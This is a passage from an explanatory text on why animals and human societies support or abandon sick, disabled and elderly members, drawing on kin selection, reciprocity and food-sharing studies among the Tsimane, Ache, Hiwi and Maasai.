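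Infected queen pupae did not signal. Their infections fell to about a third of their peak, while those of the workers kept growing. Dawson and colleagues conclude that a pupa signals when it cannot control its infection, and that the queens did not signal because they were recovering. The queens could have had a selfish reason to stay silent, since a young queen can still have thousands of offspring and a worker has none, but their recovery suggests that they were not hiding an infection that endangered the colony.

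The experiment cannot show what a dying queen would do. Queens have more to lose by signalling, and those in the experiment were also less ill, so either difference could explain why they did not signal. Dawson and colleagues expect that a queen would signal too if the infection overwhelmed her, but nobody has tested this. The workers, at least, did not spare healthy queen pupae that smelled sick.

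Sick animals that live in groups more often hide their illness than signal it, because the others may attack or exclude them. They have less reason to hide it among relatives. A wounded Matabele ant can run nearly as fast as its nestmates when it is alone, but when they are near it calls for help and slows down, which makes it easier to find and pick up. The dying worker pupa also signals its condition to relatives, who respond by killing it.

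### Why shared interests do not protect the helpless

Workers in an insect colony are usually close relatives and have no offspring of their own, so their evolutionary success depends almost entirely on the colony's. If common interests were enough to protect helpless members, an ant nest should be one of the safest places for a disabled animal.

Under Hamilton's rule, even the closest relatedness cannot make up for a benefit of zero. Suppose treating a wound takes a colony 2 units of work, and a recovered ant will do 20 more units in its life. If treatment raises the ant's chance of survival from 20 to 90 per cent, as licking did for the Matabele ants, the expected gain is 14 units, well above the 2 that treatment takes. If the ant will never work again, the gain is zero. If it carries a fungus that will spread, the gain from keeping it is negative.

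A family whose members all shared the single goal of raising as many young as possible could therefore still abandon its weakest member. Removing every conflict of interest would not have saved the ant with one leg, though such conflicts do make some cruelty worse, as when the family in Tamil Nadu planned to kill an old man and divide his land.

Some mammals have done more for a member with no prospects than these ants did, although the interests of mammals in a group overlap less. The chimpanzee mother at Mahale carried her daughter for nearly two years, perhaps because her care was less precise than the ants'. A mother who responded to any helpless infant would sometimes feed one that could never grow up, but a mother who gave up too easily might lose healthy young, which is far worse. An ant colony loses less when it wrongly abandons a worker, because it can replace her, so selection may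 have made ants quicker to stop helping. This is a guess, though it would also explain why the best mammalian cases involve infants.

The insect experiments lack the most useful comparison, which is how colonies treat members that can survive but no longer work. In nearly all of them, the abandoned member was dying, infectious, or so badly injured that it would probably have died anyway. To test this in ants, researchers would have to disable workers so that they could live for months but never work, and then see whether their nestmates kept feeding them.

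The nearest thing to such a test dates from 1882, when the British naturalist John Lubbock reported that *Formica fusca* workers took crippled nestmates into the nest, where, according to *Do They Know What They Are Doing?*, they could live safely. If the crippled ants did no work, they were the closest insect equivalent of the paralysed man at Man Bac, but if they could still clean larvae, they were more like the disabled people Dettwyler saw working in Mali.

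## Does kinship explain why families support the old?

The people who cared for the helpless were often their relatives, as were many of those who abandoned or killed them. Kin selection can explain much of the food sharing within families, but most of that food goes from older people to younger ones. Kin selection is much worse at explaining why a family keeps feeding an old person who can no longer contribute.

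### Which way food flows

Among the Ache, the Tsimane, the !Kung and several other peoples, children on average eat more food than they produce until they are 18 or 20, according to *Sociality, Food Sharing, and the Evolution of Life Histories*, which draws partly on figures that the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan published in 1994. Raising one surviving child to the age of 20 takes about ten years of an average person's food beyond what the child produces.

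Chimpanzees can feed themselves by about age five, but they never produce much more than they need. Davison and Gurven (2022), in *The importance of elders*, compared the food that female chimpanzees, hunter-gatherers and forager-farmers acquire at each age, and calculated how much of their lifetime production still lay ahead at that age.

| Age | Chimpanzees | Hunter-gatherers | Forager-farmers |
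|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21% | 66% | 64% |
| 40 | 7% | 45% | 40% |
| 50 | 2% | 24% | 21% |

The average age at which people produce food is about ten years higher than the average age at which they eat it. For chimpanzees, the difference is only 2.6 years. Human adults produce a surplus for much of their lives, and younger people eat most of it.

People in these societies produce more than they consume until late in life. There are few measurements of people over 70, but Davison and Gurven report that production seems to drop steeply when hunter-gatherers are in their 60s and when forager-farmers are in their 70s. The drop may come later for forager-farmers because many kinds of garden work need less strength and agility than foraging. The most common age for an adult to die in such societies is between 65 and 75, so many people die at about the time they would become net consumers.

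*The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* (Gurven, Stieglitz and colleagues, 2017) describes this decline among the Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in the Bolivian Amazon. Their food production peaks in their 40s, well after physical strength does. By age 60, more than 70 per cent can no longer chop down large trees, and by age 70, more than 70 per cent of the men have stopped hunting. At that age, people rarely give food to anyone outside their household. They appear to die soon after becoming unproductive, so a typical family would not have to support a helpless parent for many years.

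The age at which families produce more than they eat varies between peoples. Older Ache families, with parents in their 40s and 50s, seem to eat more than they produce, while young ones run a surplus. Among the Tsimane, the pattern is reversed.

### What Tsimane families give each other

Hooper, Gurven and colleagues (2015), in *Inclusive fitness and differential productivity across the life course determine intergenerational transfers*, measured who fed whom among 1,254 people in eight Tsimane communities. About twice a week, for 14 months on average, interviewers asked families what each member had hunted, caught or harvested in the previous two days, who had eaten it and who had received some as a gift. The researchers subtracted the food each person received from the food they gave. The table shows the results in dietary calories per day.

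| Giver and recipients | Average | Peak | In old age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father to his children | 1,107 | 1,737, in his 30s | No clear flow either way in his 70s |
| Mother to her children | 177 | 1,042, in her 30s | She receives 474 in her late 60s and 70s |
| Grandfather to his grandchildren | 223 | 337, in his 60s | Still giving in his 70s |
| Grandmother to her grandchildren | 117 | 176, in her 40s | About 50 in her late 60s and 70s, possibly zero |

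These figures leave out breastfeeding, cooking and other food processing, so they understate what women do. If a grandmother spends the day pounding rice that her son grew, the figures include the rice she eats but not her work.

Grandchildren under 12 received 164 calories a day from their grandparents even when both parents lived in the community. They received about 90 more if the mother was absent, and about 60 more if the father was.

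Hooper and colleagues also tested whether need matters more among closer kin, as Hamilton's rule suggests it should. They compared 3,279 pairs of families, each with an older and a younger family from the same community. The older family gave more if it had a larger surplus, and the younger one received more if it had a larger deficit. Both effects were stronger when the families were more closely related, and need made little difference when they were unrelated.

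This is good evidence that kinship directs food towards needy families, but weaker evidence that kin selection explains support for the old. The researchers measured need in calories and treated food as more beneficial to a family that produced less than it needed. In Hamilton's rule, benefit is measured in offspring. Need is a reasonable stand-in for that benefit when a couple has five small children, because more food should mean more surviving children. An old widow may be just as hungry, but feeding her does not lead to more births.

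Some food did flow from children to parents. Young men in their early 20s gave their parents a net 278 calories a day, which kinship easily explains if those parents were still raising the young men's siblings. The 474 calories a day that children gave their old mothers are harder to explain. If an old woman ate 1,800 calories a day, her children provided about a quarter of her food, so most of these women probably still got food from their own work or from their husbands. But the children gave more than they got back. Sons-in-law and daughters-in-law also tended to give their mothers-in-law about 206 calories a day more than they received, although they were not genetically related to them.

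### The grandmother hypothesis

In small-scale societies, women have their last child at an average age of between 35 and 42, and many then live for decades. This is surprising under Hamilton's theory of ageing, which holds that natural selection acts less strongly against harmful mutations that take effect later in adulthood. Selection removes a mutation that kills people at 20 because it prevents most of their births. A mutation that kills women at 60 prevents no births, so if births were all that mattered, such mutations would accumulate until few women lived much past menopause.

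According to the grandmother hypothesis, women live long past menopause because they can help to raise their grandchildren. The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and her colleagues developed the idea in the 1990s, partly from fieldwork among the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania. The related mother hypothesis is that an older woman's survival matters until her last child has grown up. Female killer whales may have evolved long lives after menopause for similar reasons.

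*Stay social, stay young* summarises a 2003 theory by the demographer Ronald Lee that accounts for both births and help. Selection can keep acting on people after their last birth if what they provide helps younger relatives survive and reproduce. Lee's model in effect treated everyone who shared food as perfectly related. Davison and Gurven allowed for weaker relatedness and for people failing to share.

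Their main equation gives the effect of a little more food from people of age *x* on the growth of the group that shares it:

dλ/d*P*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) × *k* × ∂*E*/∂*P*(*x*) × Σ [∂λ/∂*p*(*y*) × ∂*p*(*y*)/∂*E* + ∂λ/∂*m*(*y*) × ∂*m*(*y*)/∂*E*].

Here *P*(*x*) is the food that a person of age *x* produces and λ is the factor by which the group grows each year. *E* is the group's total production divided by its total need. The sum runs over recipients of every age *y*, where *p*(*y*) is their chance of surviving the year and *m*(*y*) is their fertility.

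More food from sixty-year-olds raises *E*. A better-fed group grows faster because it has fewer deaths and more births. The model then discounts this gain by *r*(*x*), the giver's average relatedness to the group, and by *k*, the probability that people share as the rule requires. Multiplying the result by *P*(*x*) gives the age group's total contribution.

Births and deaths respond to food through a multiplier,

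*Z* = *E*(*γ* + 1)/(*E* + *γ*),

where *γ* sets how sensitive people are to small shortages. The model multiplies fertility by *Z* and divides mortality by it. With *γ* at 0.3, a group that produces 80 per cent of the food it needs has about 5 per cent fewer births and 6 per cent more deaths than a well-fed one. At 50 per cent, births fall by 19 per cent and deaths rise by 23 per cent.

If everyone in the group is as closely related as parent and child and always shares, the food a hunter-gatherer woman provides between the ages of 50 and 80 is worth as much as having three to five more children. If average relatedness is 0.2 and people share half the time, that food is worth 0.7 to 0.8 of a child. People over 50 make up 11 per cent of the modelled hunter-gatherer population but provide nearly a quarter of the benefit from shared food.

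These results support the idea that grandmothers' work could favour a longer life. They are only a proof of concept, as Davison and Gurven acknowledge, because the model assumes that people share and does not test whether someone would do better by refusing. It also takes menopause as given.

This model values an old woman's work by all the food she produces, without subtracting what she eats, so it does not measure the value of keeping her alive. A woman who produces nothing counts as contributing nothing. One who gathers half of what she eats counts as a contributor, even though in a group that can meet most of its needs, the others would have more to eat without her.

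The model also assumes that old people get fed, because everyone receives the same proportion of what they need, regardless of age. Davison and Gurven note that the benefits would be larger if children had priority over adults, because food does more for the group's growth when it goes to the young. By that reasoning, selection in a hungry group would favour taking food from an old woman who has stopped working and giving it to her grandchildren.

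### A mother of 75 and a child of 5

A woman of 40 with a mother of 75 and a daughter of 5 is related to each of them by one half. If relatedness were all that mattered, she would have as much reason to feed one as the other.

But the benefit in Hamilton's rule depends on reproductive value, which is the number of offspring someone of a given age can still be expected to produce. Allen-Arave, Gurven and Hill (2008), in *Reciprocal altruism, rather than kin selection, maintains nepotistic food transfers*, give the usual formula. For a person of age *A*,

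*V*(*A*) = Σ [*l*(*y*)/*l*(*A*)] × *m*(*y*) × e^(−*g*(*y* − *A* + 1)),

where the sum covers every age *y* from *A* onwards. The ratio *l*(*y*)/*l*(*A*) is the chance that someone now aged *A* will live to *y*, and *m*(*y*) is fertility at that age. The last term discounts later births if the population is growing at a rate *g*, because each birth is then a smaller share of a larger population.

If the population is stable, and the daughter has a four-in-five chance of growing up and would then have five children, her reproductive value is about 4. The grandmother's is 0, because *m*(*y*) is 0 at every age she can still reach.

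Suppose food is short and the woman can help only one of them through the season. Helping either one lowers the number of children she can expect to have by 0.05, because she will be a little less likely to have another. The food would raise her daughter's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, so the benefit is 0.1 × 4, or 0.4. Half of that is 0.2, which is more than the 0.05 she loses. The same food would raise her mother's chance of survival by 40 points, but the benefit is 0.4 × 0, or zero. Kin selection would not favour feeding the mother even if the food were certain to save her and the daughter were in no danger.

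In *To give and to give not*, Gurven (2005) draws the same conclusion about food sharing in general. Among equally close relatives, more food should go to those whose reproductive value will rise most, so food should pass from old to young. Samik used much the same argument to defend leaving Kigtaq out on the ice. Kigtaq's daughter was as closely related to her mother as to her own children, and the daughter's husband was not related to Kigtaq at all.

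This calculation matters most when food is scarce. If a hunter has killed more than his family can eat before it rots, he loses almost nothing by giving some to his mother, so kin selection would favor sharing even if the benefit to the family were tiny. Kin selection could therefore explain why people feed the old in good times and stop in bad ones. It does not explain why some people go hungry to feed a helpless parent.

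### Can an old person still help her family?

Reproductive value counts only a person's own future children. Allen-Arave and colleagues point out that this undervalues old people, who may mind children, teach skills, and protect or feed their relatives.

Suppose the 75-year-old mother can still mind children, and each grandchild she minds is 2 percentage points more likely to survive. If the grandchild is the helper's own child, with a reproductive value of 4, the helper gains 1/2 × 0.02 × 4, or 0.04. But feeding the old woman raises her chance of being there to mind the child by 40 percentage points, so the expected gain is 0.016 per grandchild. With four grandchildren the gain is 0.064, which exceeds the 0.05 cost of feeding her. If the children belong to the helper's sister instead, the helper's relatedness to them is 1/4, and there must be at least seven for the gain to exceed the cost.

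Davison and Gurven report that the number of dependent grandchildren people have peaks by their mid-60s and then falls steeply. Gurven and colleagues suggest that this may be why people do not live longer, since an old person can do less for grandchildren who have survived their dangerous early years, and great-grandchildren are only half as closely related as grandchildren.

People can still give useful advice after their strength declines. Among the Tsimane, abilities that depend on accumulated knowledge keep improving with age while reasoning speed declines, and older people tell more stories, settle more quarrels and take a larger part in leading the village. Davison and Gurven modelled the value of teaching by assuming that pupils learn twice as fast between the ages of 10 and 20. When teaching took little of the teacher's time and everyone was closely related and shared with each other,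 teaching raised population growth from 1 per cent a year to between 1.06 and 1.12 per cent. When teaching took more time, the best teachers were older, because older people had less food production to give up.

An old man who cannot walk may still be worth feeding for what he knows. His value depends on whether anyone else in the camp knows it too. The doubled speed of learning is an assumption, since anthropologists disagree about how much direct teaching occurs in small-scale societies. Neither teaching nor child care explains why families support someone with severe dementia.

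Old Tsimane women seem to pass on little of the food they receive to their grandchildren. Mothers in their late 60s and 70s received a net 474 calories a day from their adult children and gave about 50, roughly a tenth, to their grandchildren. Adults who wanted to feed their own children, nieces and nephews could do it much more efficiently by giving them the food directly than by giving it to their grandmother. The old women's cooking and child care may be worth far more than the 50 calories, but the study did not measure them.

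### Love that outlasts its usefulness

A woman who feeds her mother probably does so because she loves her, not because she has worked out reproductive values. That love formed when her mother was feeding her. While both are healthy, a strong bond helps them and the children they raise. The bond may simply last after the old woman stops being useful, just as a chimpanzee mother may keep carrying an infant that will never grow up.

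Natural selection would have done little to weaken attachment to helpless relatives if helplessness was usually brief. Suppose a daughter and her mother help each other for forty years and the mother is helpless for the last one. A daughter who became less attached to people as they weakened would save a year of food. But she might also abandon her mother during an illness from which the mother would have recovered, and lose years of help with her children. Where people die soon after they stop being productive, as appears to be the case among the Tsimane, the more loyal daughter could easily leave more descendants.

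This explanation could also apply to the paralysed man at Man Bac, if his parents or siblings nursed him. They would have known him as a child before the disease disabled him, and might have kept caring for him afterwards.

Attachment can explain almost any case of care, which is a weakness of the explanation. It is less useful for explaining why the Ingalik condemned leaving a relative behind on a journey while some Netsilik saw nothing wicked in it, since there is no reason to think Netsilik daughters loved their mothers less. Comparing biological children with adopted ones would be a better test. If attachment is what matters, people should look after the old woman who raised them, whether or not she gave birth to them, and do less for a biological mother they hardly knew.

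### Gifts between Ache relatives

People may also give to their relatives because relatives are good at giving back. Allen-Arave and colleagues tested this on an Ache reservation in Paraguay, where 117 people lived in 23 households. Between February and May 1998, they watched each household for 51 to 60 hours, in three-hour blocks, and recorded what happened to the food. Families typically kept 20 to 30 per cent of the food they acquired and gave the rest to two or three other households.

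Relatives received more. But if kin selection were the reason, a household with plenty should have given much more than it received when the poorer household was closely related, but not when it was unrelated. Across the 253 possible pairs of households, poorer households got more than they gave whether or not they were related to the givers. Kinship changed the effect of need by an amount small enough to be due to chance.

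Food sharing was most reciprocal among relatives. For each extra calorie the more generous household gave, the other gave back about 0.56 more if the two were closely related, but only 0.09 more if they were unrelated. Once the researchers accounted for this pattern, kinship by itself no longer predicted who received food.

They explain the result by comparing when kinship and reciprocity favour giving. Under Hamilton's rule, a full sibling has to gain more than twice what the giver loses. If a brother repays nine times out of ten, reciprocity favours giving even when he gains only slightly more than the giver loses. Relatives often live close together, know each other well and have reasons not to cheat, so they make good exchange partners.

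The evidence against kin selection is weaker than this may suggest. The statistical models did not include distance, although related households on the reservation lived closer together and neighbours may give each other more food without keeping track of who owes what. The effect of need was also about 38 per cent larger among close relatives than among unrelated households, as kin selection predicts, though the difference was not statistically reliable. Hooper and colleagues, who did find a combined effect of kinship and need, had about thirteen times as many pairs of families and followed them for longer.

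If, as the Ache result suggests, relatives feed each other mainly because they expect food in return, being someone's mother offers little protection to an old woman who can no longer contribute. Allen-Arave and colleagues expect kin selection to matter more where repayment is unlikely, or where the recipient's reproductive value is much higher than the giver's. A helpless old parent is unlikely to repay, but her reproductive value is much lower than the giver's.

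Poorer households received extra food whether or not they were related to the givers. They may have repaid it with work, firewood or child care, which the study did not count. Givers may also have wanted a good reputation, since Ache who share generously get more help when they fall ill. Public pressure to follow the Ache norm of giving to people in need may also have contributed.

### Old people without children

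If kinship protects the old, those without children should be in the most danger. The Tsimane results give some idea of how much support they could lose, although Hooper and colleagues did not report on childless people separately. When an older family's need rose by one standard deviation, its net giving to a grown child's family fell by 0.64 of a standard deviation. Its net giving fell by 0.17 to a younger sibling's family and by 0.02 or less to more distant relatives or unrelated families.

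An older couple in need could therefore expect their own children to adjust far more than anyone else, though some of that adjustment may only mean that the couple gave less, not that they received more. Siblings are also poor insurance for a 75-year-old, since most of them are old too. Tsimane women have nine births on average, so few are likely to reach old age with no living children, but an old person whose children have all moved away may be in much the same position as someone who has none.

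The Ingalik sometimes left old people behind without carers, while the Iglulik made the whole village responsible for them. Kin selection cannot easily explain the Iglulik rule. In the hunter-gatherer and forager-farmer groups for which Davison and Gurven give figures, the average relatedness between people who live together is only about 0.08 to 0.11. At that level, kin selection would favour helping even a young person with many children still to come only if the help added about ten times as much to that person's reproduction as it took from the giver's. The Iglulik expected their villages to feed even a childless woman of 75, who would have no children and had no grandchildren to look after.

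## Does past generosity earn help later?

An old woman with no children may have fed many of her neighbours over the years. If they remember this, they have a reason to feed her now, even if they are not related to her. Some evidence suggests that foragers give more help to generous people who fall ill, but nearly all of it concerns people who soon recovered.

### Who fed the sick on an Ache reservation?

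Sharing food protects people on days when they can't get enough themselves. A hunter who rarely comes home empty-handed gains little from this protection, yet many good hunters give away most of what they catch. Gurven, Allen-Arave and colleagues (2000), in *It's a Wonderful Life*, proposed that such people receive help in return when they are too ill or injured to produce food. The title comes from the 1946 film in which a man who has always put his neighbours first faces financial ruin, and the town collects money to save him.

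The researchers tested the idea on the reservation where Allen-Arave and colleagues studied kinship, in the same months of 1998. They recorded 380 food distributions, noting who had acquired the food, who gave it, who received it and how much. They also asked 50 adults about the last time they had to stay in bed. Eleven couldn't recall a recent case. The other 39 each described one episode, including how long it lasted and who had brought them food. About three-fifths of the episodes were illnesses such as fevers and stomach pains, a quarter were injuries, and the rest were births.

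On average, these people received 3.3 items of food from 2.4 people, 1.7 of whom came from other families. Everyone received food from at least one person.

Gurven and colleagues then divided the 39 people into four types. Those who gave away more than the median share of the food they acquired, 87 per cent, counted as generous, and those in the top quarter for the amount acquired counted as high producers.

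| Type | People | Average share kept | Average amount given | Help when ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous high producers | 7 | 4.8% | 68.8 kg | More than either stingy type |
| Generous low producers | 12 | 5.5% | 10.1 kg | About as much as generous high producers |
| Stingy low producers | 17 | 31.0% | 3.8 kg | Less than either generous type |
| Stingy high producers | 3 | 15.2% | 42.8 kg | Least |

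Generous people received more food, and more meat, from more people. Producing a lot made little difference by itself. The stingy high producers had given about four times as many kilograms as the generous low producers, yet fewer people brought them food. The share people gave away therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount. Gurven and colleagues interpret this to mean that people judge fairness by comparing what someone gives with what that person could have given.

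Such a standard would help people whose strength is declining. A woman who brings home half as much as she used to can keep her good reputation by sharing most of it. Once she brings home nothing, her reputation depends on what others remember of her past sharing.

Regular sharing may also matter. People did better if their family typically gave to more than two other families each time it shared. The number of different families it gave to over the whole study made less difference.

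### Small numbers and short illnesses

The comparison between share and amount depends on three people. The high producers classed as stingy gave away about 85 per cent of their food on average, and the cutoff for being classed as generous was 87 per cent. Their neighbours may not have thought them stingy, and may have brought them so little for some other reason.

The measure of generosity also seems to include food people gave to their own spouses and children, because the typical family gave only about half of its food to other families. A father of six could then count as more generous than a bachelor, and he would also have more people at home to bring him food. Family size cannot fully explain the link between generosity and help, since generous people also had more helpers from outside their families. But the link was weaker when the researchers looked at the share of food each family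 gave to other families.

Half the illnesses lasted three and a half days or less. People who were ill for longer had more helpers, but this pattern came entirely from two people, both classed as generous, who were ill for two months and four years. Leaving them out narrowed the gap between generous and stingy people but did not close it. Nobody knows how a stingy person would have fared in an illness that long.

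Gurven and colleagues learned about the help only through interviews. Half of the episodes of illness had happened within the previous month, but the oldest had happened 14 years earlier, and the researchers compared the help given then with how the person shared food in 1998. People may also have shared more because they expected to fall ill, or because others had just looked after them. The researchers found no significant difference in how much food families kept between before and after an illness, but they could check this only for people who fell ill during the study.

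Help also varied by age and sex. Men under 35 received food from 3.4 people on average, and women over 35 from 1.7, the fewest of any group. Gurven and colleagues note that this matches the standing of these groups on Ache reservations. Their table lists twelve women over 35, but its averages are consistent only with six, so the estimate for older women is very rough. They do not report whether these women had shared less than the young men. If the women had shared as much, their generosity earned them less help.

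### Credit for people who will recover

Gurven and colleagues wrote down when it would pay a healthy person to feed a sick one. Simplified to a single patient, their condition is

*V*(*x* − *c*) + *V*(*x* + *s*/*N*) > 2*V*(*x*).

Here *x* is the food each healthy person has in an ordinary period, and *c* is the food the helper gives the patient. After recovering, the patient will share an amount *s* among *N* people. *V* is the value of a given amount of food to the person who eats it. The left side is the total value to the helper of one period with less food than usual and a later one with more, and the right side is the total value of two ordinary periods.

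If the patient will never produce food again, *s* is zero. The second term is then *V*(*x*), and the condition fails for any gift because *V*(*x* − *c*) is smaller than *V*(*x*). Past generosity affects the condition only as a sign of how much the patient will share in future. Gurven and colleagues likewise conclude that when help would do little to improve a patient's health, as in a terminal illness, people are unlikely to give any, however generous the patient has been.

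In their simulations, a generous high producer in a group of 20 produces 10 units of food per period and shares 7.5, or about 0.375 per person. If every unit of food is equally valuable, someone who gives this producer 1 unit during an illness gets it back after three healthy periods. A generous low producer shares half as much, so repayment takes six. Help given to an old low producer who may not have six healthy periods left may therefore never be fully repaid, even if she is sure to recover from her current illness.

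A patient who recovers shares with everyone, including neighbours who brought nothing, so each neighbour would do best if somebody else did the nursing. Gurven and colleagues suggest that people help anyway to protect their own reputations, since most of the extra food in their model comes from other generous people.

In the simulations, whether generosity benefits the giver depends on how often people fall ill and how much others then give them. With a 10 per cent chance of illness in each period, stingy high producers did best if each healthy generous person gave a generous patient 1 unit. Generous high producers got only 42 per cent as much value from their food as stingy ones did. When the gift rose to 2 units, the generous producers did better. Ache adults were sick on about 6.5 per cent of days, less than the lowest risk in the simulations, so generosity might need an even larger reward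 to be worthwhile. Help for generous patients is built into the simulations, so they cannot explain why people give it.

People with a good record of sharing can get this kind of help while others expect them to resume sharing, but their record does not guarantee support if they will never contribute again. The person who was helped through four years of illness was evidently sharing food again by 1998. Before contact with outsiders, the Ache reportedly killed some old women in hard times, even though those women had presumably shared food for decades.

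### The Yora, the Shiwiar and the Hiwi

Lawrence Sugiyama and R. Chacon studied illness and injury among the Yora of Peru and the Shiwiar of Ecuador, two peoples who forage and farm. According to Gurven and colleagues, Yora men were sick or injured 8 per cent of the time, or about 29 days a year. The Efe of central Africa complained of an ailment on more than a fifth of days, mostly sores, thorns and other injuries, although many of these probably did not stop them working.

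*The ecological rationality of helping others*, by Sznycer, Delton and colleagues, reports Sugiyama's estimate that 60 per cent of the people in his Shiwiar sample would have died during periods of sickness if others had not shared food with them. This is strong evidence that help in sickness matters, but it does not show who gets help. A study of living people also misses anyone who died after being left without food.

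Sugiyama and Chacon expected the best hunters to receive the most help because their skills are the hardest to replace. This is close to Tooby and Cosmides's answer to the banker's paradox. Among the Ache, however, high producers received little more help than anyone else. That result better fits another of Sugiyama and Chacon's suggestions, that people also value a dependable "loyal deputy" with no special skill. Losing the best producer may also matter much more to the Shiwiar than to the Ache, if a Shiwiar village has one outstanding hunter and an Ache reservation lives mostly on manioc.

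In 1987 and 1988, when the Hiwi of Venezuela lived almost entirely on wild food, researchers recorded 141 occasions on which people in a settlement of 106 shared food. Gurven (2006), in *The Evolution of Contingent Cooperation*, found that for every extra kilogram of meat one family gave another, it got 0.69 kilograms back. For roots, fruit and other plant foods, the return was only 0.08 kilograms, which could be due to chance. There is more reason to share meat because it is harder to get. A Hiwi hunter comes home with a kill on only about 35 per cent of his trips.

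Hiwi families that spent more hours foraging also received more food from others, even when Gurven allowed for how much they produced and how many people they had to feed. Like the Ache, the Hiwi may therefore have rewarded willingness as well as results. This could protect an unlucky hunter, or an old one who still goes out and catches little, but not someone who cannot leave the house. Gurven did not find this link between foraging time and food received among the Ache, but he had figures only for men's foraging time, and foraging supplied a small part of the reservation's food.

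Credit for past generosity may fade. Gurven split the Ache records into two periods of about a month each and tested whether gifts in the first brought gifts in return in the second. They did, but the link, measured in kilograms, was less than half as strong as when he counted gifts and returns over the whole study. Food given away twenty years ago might count for very little, but the study lasted less than three months, which is too short to show this.

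There is a reason to keep sharing with people who return only a little. Gurven (2004), in *Reciprocal altruism and food sharing decisions among Hiwi and Ache hunter–gatherers*, starts from the fact that a meal is worth more to a hungry person than to a full one. If a hunter kills an animal that provides an amount *F*, and gives an amount *A* to *n* families who each return a proportion *P* of their share, the value to him is

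(*F* − *A*)^*k* + *n*(*PA*/*n*)^*k*,

where *k* is between 0 and 1. The smaller *k* is, the less he gains from eating more at one sitting.

Suppose that *F* is 100 and *k* is 0.5, so that the value of a meal is the square root of its size. If the hunter keeps everything, he gets 10. If he keeps 25 and gives 15 to each of five families, he gets 5 from his own meal, and another 5 if each family returns a single unit on a different day. So he breaks even when each family returns a fifteenth of what it received. An old couple who bring him an occasional handful of fruit could still be worth feeding from a large kill, but he gains nothing by feeding them if they return nothing.

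High producers usually give more than they get back, and Gurven suggests that their giving is a kind of insurance that brings them help when they are sick. The earlier Ache study only partly supports this, because high producers who were less generous seem to have received little in return, even though they had given large amounts.

### Secret gifts to a stranger

People often feel grateful to someone who has sacrificed for them, and may want to help that person without calculating what they will get back. If gratitude lasts, it could protect that person when they can no longer give anything. Sznycer and colleagues tested whether people sacrifice more for someone who would sacrifice for them, when that person cannot repay the help. They did not measure gratitude directly.

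In the first experiment, 132 students each read a short account of a stranger's life. Some read about a happy student planning to study abroad, and others about one who had been sick for most of the previous school year and was struggling to finish the course. The stranger was fictional, and the researchers excluded participants who suspected this. Each participant then made ten choices between money for themselves and $19 for the stranger. The choices were secret and neither person could share the money afterwards, so the stranger had no way to return the favour. Participants gave up about $5 to help the happy student and $11 to help the needy one.

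In the second experiment, 156 students also saw ten choices that the stranger had supposedly made about them. In one version, the stranger had given up substantial sums to benefit the participant, while in the other, the stranger had passed money on only when keeping it would have meant a loss. The options offered the participant the same amounts in both versions, so only the stranger's willingness to sacrifice differed.

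Participants gave up $13 to deliver $21 to a stranger who had been willing to sacrifice for them, and $6 to deliver the same amount to one who had not. Once participants knew whether the stranger had been willing, the stranger's need made no clear difference overall. Need seemed to matter only when the stranger had been unwilling, perhaps because participants thought a needy person could not afford to be generous. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference in the effect of need between willing and unwilling strangers did not reach the usual level of statistical significance.

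A third experiment, with 86 students, tested whether a stranger's generosity made people forget the stranger's need. All the participants read about the needy student. They felt as much compassion for the stranger who made sacrifices as for the one who did not, but gave up $14 for the first and $9 for the second. So they still recognised the need, but seem to have relied on something other than need or compassion when deciding how much to give.

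These students and the Ache appear to have judged people in much the same way. The students responded to what the stranger was willing to give up, even though the amounts on offer were the same. The Ache seem to have responded more to the share people gave than to how much it weighed.

Sznycer and colleagues think natural selection favoured treating a promising stranger as a possible long-term partner, because our ancestors would often have met a stranger again. A modern student may therefore respond this way even when the choice is secret and no partnership can follow, and they do not consider this irrational. If they are right, people could also keep helping a benefactor who has become helpless, much as attachment to a mother can continue after she is no longer useful.

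But helping in these experiments was very different from nursing someone. Participants received money only if they rolled two sixes, and then for just one of their ten choices, so choosing to give up $11 in the first experiment meant giving up about three cents on average. The needy stranger had also recovered from the illness and was likely to do well in future. Sznycer and colleagues acknowledge that people might prefer a healthy stranger to one whose troubles would permanently limit what they could give. In a better test, participants would decide whether to spend substantial time and effort helping a real benefactor who could never return the favour.

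### Giving without keeping accounts

A group can also make need the reason for giving. Among the Maasai, herders in East Africa, two people can form a lasting relationship called *osotua*, which means "umbilical cord". *Principles of cooperation across systems* summarises its rules as "ask only if in need, give if you are asked and able". Someone who receives an animal this way owes nothing for it. The Maasai also lend livestock under an arrangement called *esile*, or debt, in which people keep accounts and must repay what they receive.

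Suppose each family needs at least 50 cattle to live. A drought leaves one herder with 30, while his partner still has 80. Under osotua, he can ask for 20, and his partner, who will have 60 left, should give them. If disease then reduces the first herder's herd to 45, he can ask for five more. Under esile, he would still owe the first 20, and a lender might reasonably refuse to lend more until he repaid them. If the lender refused, he would lose his herd, even though five more cattle could have saved it.

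*Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) compared the two systems by simulating pairs of herders on a computer. Herds survived longer and wealth was more equal under need-based giving (osotua) than under account-keeping. In an earlier simulation by Aktipis and others, osotua also did better than no giving, or giving that was just as frequent but ignored need. These simulations show that the rules could work well if people followed them, but they don't measure how often the Maasai do.

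The rules do not require the person who asks for help to be likely to recover. Taken literally, they would oblige a herder to help a partner who could never rebuild his herd, year after year, for as long as the herder had animals to spare. This is more help than reciprocity would provide. A partner cheats if he asks when he is not in need or refuses when he could give, but a partner who never gives because he never has anything to spare has broken no rule.

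Osotua seems to be meant for temporary trouble. Herders usually ask for livestock after a drought, disease or theft. According to *Node Survival in Networks under Correlated Attacks*, they ask only for as many animals as they visibly need to restore the herd to a sustainable size. After that, the herd can grow by itself. An old man who cannot walk or dress himself needs daily care, and a gift of cattle helps him only if somebody else looks after both him and the animals. The simulations do not include people who need this kind of care.

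The rule is also harder to keep when the need is permanent. If a partner loses ten cattle every year because he can no longer herd, the other must give him ten every year to keep his herd above 50. A herder with 80 cattle whose own herd wasn't growing could do this for three years before he had none to spare. People who foresaw this would avoid forming a partnership with someone already disabled, so the rule best protects those who formed their partnerships while they were healthy.

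Insurance depends on a similar uncertainty. As *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game* explains, insurers cannot tell whether a particular person will suffer a loss, but they can be fairly confident how many people in a large group will. Permanent disability could be covered this way. Ten healthy young herders do not know which of them will break his back, so all may gain from promising to support whoever does, provided the others keep the promise afterwards.

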